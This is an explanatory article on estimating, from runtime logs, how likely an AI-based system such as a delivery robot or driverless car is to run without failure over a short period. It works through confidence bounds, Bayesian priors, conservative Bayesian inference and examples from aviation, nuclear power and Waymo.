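# Estimating from runtime records whether an AI system will run without failure over a short period

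## What a claim about the next hour of operation says

Reliability assessment is the branch of engineering that estimates how likely a system is to run without failure for a given time. Engineers developed its methods for hardware and conventional software, and now apply them to systems with machine-learned parts, such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and chatbots. These systems usually leave a log as they run. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proposed analysing recorded runtime data statistically to learn whether an AI-based system can run without failure "in the next hour, with high probability".

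Bensalem and colleagues turn to runtime data because checks before deployment fall short. First, formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a neural network behaves correctly over a whole range of inputs, does not scale. The approximate methods they reviewed in 2023 could handle networks of up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in real use have millions. Second, classical safety-critical systems work in largely static and predictable surroundings, whereas engineers choose machine learning for open settings such as city traffic, where nobody can list in advance everything the system will meet. They sketch a monitor that compares each new input with clusters of recorded ones, but leave the step from there to an overall reliability figure as future work.

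### Demands, hours and the conditions of use

Reliability is the probability that a system operates without failure over a stated period under stated conditions. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) name failure, time and environment as the three elements of such a definition. An operator has to specify all three before reading the log. A failure is an event in which the system does not deliver the required service. Someone who decides what counts as a failure after seeing the data can get almost any answer.

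Some systems act on separate occasions, such as classifying an image or making a trip, and engineers call each occasion a demand. The probability of failure per demand, q, is the chance that the system fails on a random demand from its real use. If the outcomes are independent and q stays the same, the probability of no failure in n demands is (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.001, the system has a 99.9% chance of completing the next demand without failure, but only about a 37% chance of completing the next thousand without failure.

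For systems that run continuously, the natural quantity is the failure rate λ, the expected number of failures per hour (or per mile). If a period t is divided into n very short slices, the chance of failure in each is close to λt/n, so the formula for demands gives a probability of no failure close to (1 − λt/n)^n. As the slices shrink, this tends to exp(−λt). At λ = 0.001 failures per hour, the probability of no failure is 99.9% for one hour, 97.6% for a day and 37% for 1,000 hours. The formula requires a constant rate and independence between one stretch of operation and the next. *Guidelines for statistical testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) describes this as the usual assumption for continuously operating systems, but it may not hold for a particular system.

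A fixed, deterministic program that fails on some input will fail on that input every time. We can still speak of the chance that it will fail because, according to Strigini and Littlewood, nobody knows which inputs trigger failures or which inputs will come next.

The second of these depends on how people use the system. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the system meets in use. Under that profile, q is the total probability of the inputs on which the system fails. Suppose a robot fails at 1 in 100 icy kerbs and 1 in 10,000 dry ones. If 2% of its kerbs are icy, q is about 0.0003 per kerb. If 20% are icy, q is about 0.0021, seven times as high, even though the robot has not changed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a product's reliability means its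 reliability in a particular environment. They added that reliability growth models, the most mature forecasting technique at the time, could not transfer a prediction from one environment to another.

A record must also include exposure, the amount of operation during which a failure could have occurred and been recorded, because a failure rate cannot be calculated from a count alone. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) illustrates this with public records from four companies that tested self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The records contain 479 events in which a car left autonomous mode. The companies rank differently by total events than by events per mile.

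Strigini and Littlewood advise choosing a time scale on which the failure rate is roughly constant. A program that runs at irregular intervals can fail only while it is running, so processor time usually suits it better than calendar time. For flight controls, Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 1993 measuring the failure rate per flight instead of per hour, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing. An hourly rate could also suit a delivery robot poorly if most of its failures happen at road crossings and it makes forty crossings in some hours and none in others.

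Finally, there has to be a procedure for deciding whether a failure occurred, which engineers call the oracle. It may be a person who reads incident reports, a rule that runs over sensor data, or another model. The oracle can miss failures or report ones that didn't happen, so a log without failures shows only that the oracle reported none.

### An estimate, a bound and a forecast

People often run together three different statements about a system's reliability.

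An estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. It is a best guess and does not reflect the amount of evidence behind it. Two failures in 1,000 hours give the same estimate as 200 failures in 100,000 hours.

A confidence bound is a limit computed from the data that takes the amount of evidence into account. If a 95% upper bound were recomputed from many fresh samples, about 95% of the results would be at or above the true value. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case in which the operator of a customer-support chatbot will accept the service only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. The analysis gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate is below the threshold but the bound is above it, so the evidence does not support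 acceptance, though it does not show that the true probability exceeds 2.5% either. The 95% describes how reliably the procedure produces a valid bound, not the chance that the next conversation goes well.

A predictive probability is the probability that no failure occurs within the horizon (the future amount of operation that a forecast covers), averaged over what is unknown about the failure rate λ. Suppose an assessor thinks it 90% likely that λ is 0.0001 per hour and 10% likely that it is 0.01. For the next hour, the predictive probability of no failure is 0.9 × exp(−0.0001) + 0.1 × exp(−0.01), or about 99.9%. Putting the average rate, 0.00109, into exp(−λt) gives practically the same answer. Over 1,000 hours, however, the average rate gives 34%, while the predictive probability is 81%, because the system most likely has the lower rate and would then probably run without failure. Using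 the average rate therefore works well for short horizons but badly underestimates the probability of no failure over long ones.

An operator who asks about the next hour wants a predictive probability. The 90% and the 10% in that calculation must come from a source other than the log.

Bensalem and colleagues write the guarantee they want in a different form, P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where both ε and δ are small. The number ε caps the system's probability of error on inputs from the operational profile, so ε = 0.001 allows at most one error per thousand demands on average. The number δ caps the chance that the claim about ε is false because of misleading data. Collecting more data can shrink either number while the other stays fixed, without making the system any better.

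These two numbers do not combine into one good forecast. Take ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, and read δ as a 5% chance that the true error probability is above ε by an unknown amount. In the worst case, the system always fails if its error probability is above ε. The operator can then promise at most a 0.95 × 0.999, or about 94.9%, chance that the next demand succeeds, well below the 99.9% that ε alone suggests. Nobody expects the worst case, but ruling it out takes information that the formula does not include.

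Bensalem and colleagues accept that their form is weaker than a deterministic guarantee, under which no failure ever occurs, and weaker than what they call a probabilistic guarantee, which directly gives the probability of no failure. They consider a deterministic guarantee infeasible in an uncertain environment and say that practical methods for a tight probabilistic guarantee are missing. This is in some tension with their own question, because "In the next hour, with high probability", taken literally, requires a probabilistic guarantee.

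### How reliability differs from accuracy, safety and security

A high benchmark score does not show whether an AI system will run without failure for the next hour. Benchmark designers often pick hard tasks to expose weaknesses, and Zhao argues that these tasks need not resemble what a given user will ask for. Pan and colleagues similarly object that average accuracy measures capability but hides how long the system ran, whether its failures came in clusters and how severe they were. Benchmark results can still be evidence of reliability if someone justifies the link between the test items and real use.

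Counting bugs is no better, since many bugs rarely cause failures. A 1984 study of large IBM software products found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures per year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

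Safety is freedom from intolerable harm. A robot that halts on the pavement twice a day is unreliable but may still be safe. For statistical purposes, Strigini and Littlewood treat safety as reliability with respect to dangerous failures, so most of the methods for estimating reliability also apply to safety. Identifying which failures are dangerous still requires a separate hazard analysis.

Security is harder to cover because attackers choose inputs that cause failures, and these inputs need not follow the operational profile. A thousand hours of ordinary use without failure are therefore weak evidence about what happens under attack.

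### A standard in preparation

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 25570, for this kind of assessment. Their joint committee on AI held a vote on the project from 29 October 2024 to 27 January 2025. The proposal, ISO/IEC's *Information Technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), covers methods, metrics and procedures for assessing an AI system's reliability "from a statistical perspective". It does not cover whether an output is factually correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust. Work began on 12 February 2025, according to the German standards body's project record, DIN's *Information Technology*. In mid-2026 the document was still a working draft, the stage before a committee draft, so its content may change.

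The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Outline for Form 4* gives the proposal's definitions. It keeps an older ISO/IEC definition of "reliability" as consistent intended behaviour and results, which does not mention time. A separate term, "reliability level", measures failure-free operation for a specified period under stated conditions, and this is the sense that applies to a claim about the next hour. The outline also lists statistical models that describe how failures arrive over time, including the nonhomogeneous Poisson process and the Weibull and Gompertz models. Analysts fit these models to recorded failures, so they will be of little help to an operator whose log contains none.

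In one of the outline's examples, after extensive testing, a business-rule engine in a banking product reportedly had a probability of 10^−8 of running for one hour without failure. At a constant rate, that means about 18 failures per hour. Either the assessors counted very minor events as failures or the figure is a mistake, but the outline includes no data to show which. The outline then describes a target of an 85% chance of surviving 24 hours, which corresponds to roughly one failure in 150 hours.

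### A delivery robot with 1,000 hours and no failure

An operator might want to know the probability that a robot carrying parcels along city pavements will run for the next hour without failure. The operator has defined a failure in advance as a collision, or a delivery that the robot cannot finish unless a person comes out to it. The log covers 1,000 hours of operation and shows no failures. Dividing failures by hours gives a rate of zero, which implausibly implies that the robot will never fail.

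There are four main alternatives. The first is to use only the record and ask how high the failure rate could be before 1,000 hours without failure became implausible. The second adds prior confidence, which is the probability an assessor gives to a claim about the robot before looking at its operating record. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) explain that checks made before operation support this confidence indirectly, by giving grounds to believe that faults are rare. The third is to model a failure rate that changes over time, because the robot may have had several software updates during those hours. The fourth is to estimate the risk of the present situation, because an average failure rate doesn't describe the risk when a robot is about to cross an icy road at dusk.

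## Estimating from the record alone

An operator who relies on the record alone needs two numbers, the exposure and the count of failures, which for the robot are 1,000 hours and zero. Nobody has to judge how skilled the developers were, how realistic their simulator was or whether they understand their own neural network. An assessor who distrusts the manufacturer can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. The record also reflects the whole system, including interactions between sensors, software and street that nobody thought to analyse. This matters most for machine-learned systems, given the limits of formal verification. The evidence may also cost nothing to collect. Söhnlein and Saglietti, who applied the approach to the software of an automatic gear control, point out that companies may already hold operating data on a component from its earlier uses.

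### From no failures to an upper bound

Suppose a system has completed n independent demands without failure. The formula (1 − q)^n now gives the probability of this clean record. With n = 1,000 and q = 0.01 it is about 0.00004, so a q that high is hard to believe. With q = 0.001 it is 0.37, so that value remains quite possible. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which the probability has dropped to 5%:

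(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 1,000 demands without failure, the 95% upper bound on q is 0.00299. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound after n demands without failure is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. Statisticians round this to 3/n and call it the rule of three.

If a system runs continuously with a constant failure rate λ, the number of failures in T hours follows a Poisson distribution. Setting the probability of no failures, exp(−λT), to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, which is the same rule without the approximation. The robot's bound is therefore about 0.003 failures per hour. A different confidence level changes only the numerator, which is 0.69 for 50%, 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. In Söhnlein and Saglietti's example, 46,052 correct runs support the claim, at 99% confidence, that q is at most 0.0001.

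They also list the conditions for such a bound. The choice of one run must not influence the choice of the next, the outcome of one run must not influence the outcome of another (correlated outcomes would provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones), and the runs must occur as often as they will in operation. The failure probability should also be roughly the same for all inputs. The arithmetic doesn't require this last condition, because if the runs are random draws from the operational profile, each fails with the same overall probability q, however unevenly the failures are spread across inputs. Uniformity matters when a component moves to a new application with a different mix of inputs, which is the use Söhnlein and Saglietti have in mind.

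### When the log contains failures

If the robot had failed once, the operator would ask at what rate so few failures would be surprising. With x failures in T hours, the exact 95% upper bound is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance. Writing m for the expected number of failures λT, the operator solves

exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^x/x!) = 0.05

and divides m by T. With x = 0 this is the rule of three again.

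| Failures in 1,000 hours | m at the 95% bound | Bound on failures per hour | Next hour without failure, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.0030 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.0047 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.0063 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 0.0105 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 0.0170 | 0.983 |

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, instead of 5% on one side. For demands, the same construction with binomial probabilities is called the Clopper–Pearson interval.

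Many textbooks offer a shortcut based on the normal distribution, x ± 1.96√x, but it works badly when there are few failures. For zero failures the interval has zero width, and for three it runs from −0.4 to 6.4, although the number of failures can't be negative. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several well-known estimates of test mileage for using the normal distribution at low crash counts, and works out 95% limits for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. One of the estimates it criticises is from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a study for the US research organisation RAND. The criticism is only partly fair, since *Driving to Safety* derives its best-known figure from the exact binomial formula and recommends the normal approximation only for more than 30 expected failures.

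Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses exact intervals on a large operating record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its published figures imply three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers over the same distance. The exact 95% interval for three events is 0.62 to 8.77, or 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. The upper end is about fourteen times the lower end, but the whole interval is far below the human benchmark of 0.21. If that benchmark is fair, the record is enough to conclude that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of these crashes than human drivers, without any judgement about how Waymo built its software.

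### How long a record the next hour requires

The operator turns the bound into a claim about future operation by putting it into exp(−λt), where t is the horizon. After T hours without failure, the probability of no failure in the next t hours is at least exp(−2.996 t/T), which equals 0.05^(t/T). For the robot, this lower bound is 0.05^0.001, or 0.997, for the next hour, 0.93 for the next day, and 0.05 for another 1,000 hours. All three claims hold at 95% confidence, but as the earlier example with ε and δ showed, the operator can't simply combine that 95% with the 0.997 into one forecast.

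The calculation also runs backwards, from a desired claim to the record it requires. Suppose the operator wants a probability of at least R of no failure over T_future, at confidence γ. The rate must then be no higher than ln(1/R)/T_future. A clean record of length T_past bounds the rate at ln(1/(1 − γ))/T_past. The bound is low enough when

T_past/T_future = ln(1/(1 − γ)) / ln(1/R)

or more. For R = 0.999 and γ = 0.95 the ratio is 2.996/0.0010005, or about 3,000. A claim of 0.999 for one hour therefore needs about 3,000 hours without failure, and the same claim for one day needs 3,000 days, or just over eight years. The robot's 1,000 hours support it for only the next 20 minutes.

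Raising R requires a much longer record. At 95% confidence, a claim of R = 0.99 needs a record about 300 times the horizon, and a claim of 0.9999 needs one about 30,000 times the horizon. Raising the confidence has a much smaller effect. At R = 0.999, going from 95% to 99% confidence lengthens the record from about 3,000 to 4,600 times the horizon.

### A single probability for the next hour

Littlewood and Strigini use a Bayesian calculation to get a predictive probability instead of a bound. The assessor assigns a prior weight to each possible failure rate, multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed record at that rate, and rescales the results to sum to one.

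The simplest choice is a flat prior, with equal weight for every rate. After T hours without failure, the weights follow the density T exp(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over that density gives

∫ exp(−λt) × T exp(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t)

The robot has a probability of 1,000/1,001, or 0.999, of getting through the next hour without failure, but only one half of getting through the next 1,000 hours. Under a flat prior, a system with a failure-free record of any length has an even chance of running for that long again without failure. The calculation for demands is almost identical. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's method for its first car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It gives the example of a sensor that missed none of 1,000 pedestrians and predicts a 1/1,002 chance that the sensor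 will miss the next one.

Many statisticians prefer the Jeffreys prior because it leads to the same conclusions whether one works with failures per hour or hours per failure. It gives a rate λ a weight proportional to 1/√λ, and so favours low rates. Using it in Littlewood and Strigini's general formula changes the prediction to √(T/(T + t)). The robot's figures rise to 0.9995 for the next hour and 0.71 for the next 1,000 hours.

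| Robot's horizon | 95% lower bound | Flat prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.997 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 |
| 24 hours | 0.931 | 0.977 | 0.988 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The change of prior halves the predicted risk for the next hour, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, with the same log and the same robot. The forecast therefore depends on judgement as well as on the record. Littlewood and Strigini tried a prior so weak that the data alone would determine the forecast, but with zero failures it produced no usable forecast. They admit that the flat prior is unrealistic too, because it treats a rate between 100 and 101 failures per hour as just as likely, beforehand, as one between 0 and 1.

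The confidence bound isn't entirely free of a prior either. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) compares the mileage required by the RAND formula with that required under a uniform prior on the probability of failure per mile. The two differ by exactly one mile. The classical bound needs no prior if people read it as a statement about how often the procedure errs. But an operator who reads it as "this robot's rate is 95% likely to be below 0.003" has adopted something very close to a flat prior, usually without noticing. Under the Jeffreys prior, the corresponding limit would be 0.0019.

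### Targets that no feasible record can support

Aircraft regulators have long required that catastrophic failures occur less than once in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this limit as reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But it is hard to show that a system meets the limit. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

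Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is weak evidence about the rate. They classify a rate above 10⁻³ per hour as "low reliability", and the robot's record cannot rule out a rate that high.

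A short test adds little to the confidence of a Bayesian who starts with more of it. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an assessor who wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but who can test it for only 1,000. Under one prior that would let a failure-free test achieve this, the assessor is already 46% confident before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

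Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

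In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure silly because it assumes only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and a fleet that size would drive the 275 million miles in about five months. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before releasing the cars to the public, and 100,000 cars in daily use would already have been released. Strigini, in the message Jones was answering, pointed out that the calculation assumes unchanging cars and conditions. Both change, so he regards the mileage as a check on overoptimistic claims under the best possible circumstances.

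Waymo reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, so its fleet must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026. That does not complete the RAND demonstration, because the record contains deaths. A 2026 newspaper report, *Data*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was killed by another vehicle. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into a Waymo car's path. Waymo's software may have done nothing wrong in either case, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so an analyst cannot exclude blameless deaths from Waymo's record alone. Under the exact bound, the required distance rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to 435 million with one and 578 million with two. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité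 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reported in September 2026 that the company did not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

One way to shorten the record is to count a more frequent event. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, which by his reading of the RAND graph lowers the requirement to about a million miles. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. This is a plausible judgement about cars, but a record of miles without crashes cannot confirm it. If driverless cars had fewer but worse crashes, the shorter record would be misleading about the risk of death.

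Another way is to test the parts separately. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the next pedestrian, and the car fails to brake, is about 0.000011. Testing only the car as a whole would take around 100,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same figure. The hundredfold reduction in testing comes entirely from knowing the design and assuming independence, so the estimate no longer rests on the record alone.

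### Why aviation and nuclear power went different ways

For design faults, Western civil aviation regulators accept evidence that the developers followed high-quality practices, as set out in guidelines such as DO-178C (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*). They do not require a statistical demonstration that software meets the 10⁻⁹ target. The committee that drafted the early guidelines explained that it had looked for ways to estimate the probability of remaining software errors and found none that it could trust to the level required. Littlewood and Strigini criticised regulators for demanding an extremely low failure probability that they cannot check, then certifying software on evidence that falls far short of showing it.

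The UK nuclear regulator asks for evidence of "production excellence", which covers how the developers built the system, and for independent measures that build confidence in the result, including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues find this more realistic than the aviation approach, but they note that nuclear plants have several diverse layers of protection, so no single system needs anything like 10⁻⁹. Under guidance from the early 1990s, assessors could not assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software.

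Testing can establish that number. At 95% confidence it takes about 30,000 demands without failure, and the 46,052 runs in Söhnlein and Saglietti's example would establish it at 99%. Demands on a shutdown system are also rare, and testers can simulate them much faster than a reactor produces them. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for their 10⁻⁹ mission, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs over a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input per month would need 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They warn that this is optimistic, since slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check every answer. Faster testing helps much less with a robot on a pavement, unless its operator can justify a simulation of the street.

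Both industries, then, accept the same statistics but need to show different things. Ashmore (2014) concludes from this, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, that standards are unlikely to require quantification, because it is feasible for only some systems. A developer who does only what the standard requires may therefore miss chances to reduce risk where measurement would have worked.

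### A short claim renewed every hour

The robot's operator wants confidence that it will run without failure over a short period, not a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Bishop and colleagues take a similar approach to self-driving cars, where one can claim, for example, a 90% probability that a fleet will have no accident in the next year instead of proving a tiny accident rate. A shorter period requires a proportionally shorter record, and 3,000 hours is a realistic amount of operation for a delivery robot.

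But operators seldom need a robot for just one hour. Suppose the robot keeps running and its operator recalculates the flat-prior forecast every hour. The first forecast is 1,000/1,001, the next is 1,001/1,002, and so on, each slightly higher than the last. The chance that the robot gets through all of these hours without failure is the product of the forecasts, in which everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. For 1,000 more hours, that chance is 1,000/2,000, or one half. For a year of round-the-clock operation, it is about 10%. A rule that allowed the robot to run whenever its next hour had at least a 0.999 chance of success would never stop it before its first failure, even though a failure within the year was about 90% likely from the start.

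Fleets reach that point sooner, because a thousand identical robots accumulate 1,000 hours of operation in one hour. If the operator has only one robot's log, a flat prior gives a one-half chance that the whole fleet will get through its first hour without failure.

An operator can limit the risk over a longer horizon. Under the flat prior, a 10% limit allows the robot another 111 hours. If those pass without failure, the longer record justifies a slightly longer second permit, again at 10%. Seven such permits in a row would carry a 52% chance of at least one failure. Splitting the first 111 hours into shorter permits doesn't change the robot's 10% chance, as estimated today, of failing during them.

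Renewing the forecast each hour gives the operator a chance to stop after the first failure. That may be good enough if the failure is a robot stuck at a kerb, and hourly forecasts are then a sensible way to run the service. But if the first failure is a fatal collision, stopping comes too late, and the operator should have set a risk limit for the robot's whole working life.

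## Combining the record with prior confidence

Under the flat prior, a failure becomes nearly certain if the robot runs for long enough, so a log alone cannot justify confidence that the robot will run without failure over a working life much longer than the log covers. But the operator also has evidence from before the first recorded hour. Engineers had tested the robot in simulation and on closed courses, and somebody had judged it safe enough for a pavement. Researchers at City, University of London have developed a way to count this earlier evidence without overstating it.

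Like the claim about a fleet's next year, the forecasts by Bishop and colleagues concern whether any mishap will happen in a stated period. They treat the failure probability per demand as only a step in the calculation. An operator who bounds the robot's failure rate at 0.003 per hour and then forecasts as if the rate were 0.003 ignores the possibility that the robot has no relevant faults.

Evidence from development bears mainly on the possibility that the system has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that there are no scientific grounds for saying that a given set of precautions produces a failure rate below a given number. However, the precautions aim to remove faults, and in a simple enough product they sometimes remove them all. An assessor may therefore find it easier to defend a probability that the product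 is free of faults than a figure for its failure rate.

This probability, P, is the prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause the failures in question. With P = 0.9, the system has at least a 90% chance of running without failure for any length of time. This holds for any mix of the inputs the claim covers, because a system without such faults fails on none of them. An assessor relying on a bound on q instead would have to show that q is at most about 0.00001 to be 90% sure of 10,000 demands without failure.

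### Placing the doubt where it hurts most

P does not indicate how often the system fails if it has faults. A conventional Bayesian analysis would describe this with a complete prior distribution, but Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply one. People judge probabilities well when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but a software expert sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

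Picking a cautious-looking distribution doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an assessor sets P = 0.5 and spreads the other half evenly over all values of q from 0 to 1. This prior looks very pessimistic because it implies that a faulty system fails on half of all demands on average. However, a short clean record practically rules out such a system, which would fail almost at once. After 1,000 demands without failure, this prior gives a 99.95% chance of completing another 1,000, while the least favourable prior with the same P gives 83%.

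Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to find that least favourable prior. The assessor fixes only what the evidence justifies, here the value of P, and then finds the lowest forecast that any prior with this P could produce.

The search is easier because the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate. Suppose faulty systems have, on average, a 50% chance of surviving the past record. If every faulty system has that same chance, the probability of surviving both the past record and a second period of the same length is 0.25. If half have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, the probability is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, or 0.41, because the better systems are likely to survive twice. Strigini and Povyakalo prove in general that spreading the remaining probability over several rates can only raise the predicted chance of survival.

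It remains to find the worst single rate. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would have survived the past record, and let k = T_future/T_past. The faulty system would survive both past and future with probability x^(1+k). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of no failure in the future period:

(P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

With P = 0.9 and a horizon five times as long as the record, the formula gives these values:

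| x, chance that a faulty system survived the record | Probability of no failure over the horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.989 |
| 0.50 | 0.949 |
| 0.69 | 0.940 |
| 0.90 | 0.963 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 |

A very unreliable system would probably have failed already, and a very reliable one will probably keep running without failure. The forecast is lowest between these extremes, at x of about 0.69, where it is 0.94, the figure that Bishop and colleagues publish. For the robot's 1,000 hours, that value of x corresponds to about one failure in 2,700 hours. A robot with that failure rate could easily have run for 1,000 hours without failing, but it would have an 84% chance of failing within the next 5,000 hours.

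Bishop and colleagues also turn the calculation round and ask how much prior confidence a claim requires. These are some of their results:

| k, horizon divided by record | P for a 90% chance of no mishap | P for 95% | P for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 0.0092 | 0.071 | 0.53 |

When the horizon is 100 times as long as the record, the record adds very little, so the assessor must already have almost all the confidence claimed. An assessor needs just 7% prior confidence to make a 95% claim when the horizon is 1/25 as long as the record.

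### What this gives for the next hour

The robot's next hour is only a thousandth of its record, so k = 0.001. For such short horizons the worst case has a simple limit, worked out here from Strigini and Povyakalo's formula. Write x as exp(−u), where u is the number of failures that a faulty robot would have had, on average, during the record. The probability of a failure over the horizon is

(1 − P)e^(−u)(1 − e^(−ku)) / (P + (1 − P)e^(−u))

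The factor 1 − e^(−ku) is never larger than ku, so the whole expression is at most k times

(1 − P)u e^(−u) / (P + (1 − P)e^(−u))

This is largest when (u − 1)e^u = (1 − P)/P, and its value there is u − 1. Therefore

probability of failure ≤ k · W((1 − P)/(eP))

where W is the Lambert function, meaning that W(z) is the number w for which w·e^w = z. For the robot, the limit gives the next-hour column below, and minimising the full formula gives the other two:

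| Prior confidence P | Next hour | Next 24 hours | Next 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99996 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.993 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.9989 | 0.974 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.9974 | 0.940 | 0.18 |
| 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Two assessors who disagree strongly about the robot, one with P = 0.1 and one with P = 0.01, have almost the same guarantee for the next hour. Every further tenfold reduction in P adds at most 0.0023 to the probability of failure. An operator who only wants to know about the next hour therefore doesn't need to resolve much of the disagreement about P. But over the next 1,000 hours, the two assessors' guarantees are 48% and 18%.

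If an assessor's P is about 0.12, the limit guarantees a forecast of at least 0.999 for the next hour, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. The flat prior also gives a forecast of 0.999.

If P = 0, there is no guarantee. The calculation then allows for a robot that fails every few minutes and ran for 1,000 hours without failure by extreme luck, because there is no other explanation of the clean log to consider. Even a little prior confidence in a good robot makes luck a very improbable explanation after 1,000 hours.

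Before a system has operated, its estimated risk comes mostly from the chance that its safety claim is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a claim that an accident has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per demand. If the claim is 99% likely to be right, and the probability could otherwise be as high as 10⁻³, the risk on the next demand is up to about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Claiming a smaller probability with the same confidence would barely reduce this risk. A clean record reduces it by making the higher accident probability increasingly unlikely. For the robot with P = 0.9, the record raises the guaranteed probability of an hour without failure from 0.9 to 0.99996.

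### The confidence horizon and growing fleets

Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the longest future operation over which the probability of no mishap stays above a chosen level. With P = 0.92 and a chosen level of 95%, the horizon is five times the length of the record, or 5,000 hours for the robot. Under a flat prior, the 95% horizon is only 53 hours, so nearly all of the difference comes from the judgement that P is 0.92.

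The horizon grows as long as the system runs without a mishap. A fixed fleet that has operated safely for two months can be allowed another ten months. Under the flat prior, repeatedly renewing short permits leads almost surely to a failure, but prior confidence limits this risk. If P really is 0.92, the chance that the robot ever fails is at most 8%, however often the operator renews its permit.

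A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster, because the horizon counts total operation and more vehicles accumulate it in less time. Suppose that a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate and that each vehicle operates equally often. After a time t, the fleet size is proportional to t and the fleet's accumulated operation to t². If the confidence horizon in calendar time is h, the accumulated operation at t + h may be k + 1 times what it was at t:

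(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

With k = 5, a year of mishap-free operation covers about another year and five months, compared with five years for a fixed fleet. The production rate cancels out, so this period is the same for fast and slow factories, provided that neither speeds up.

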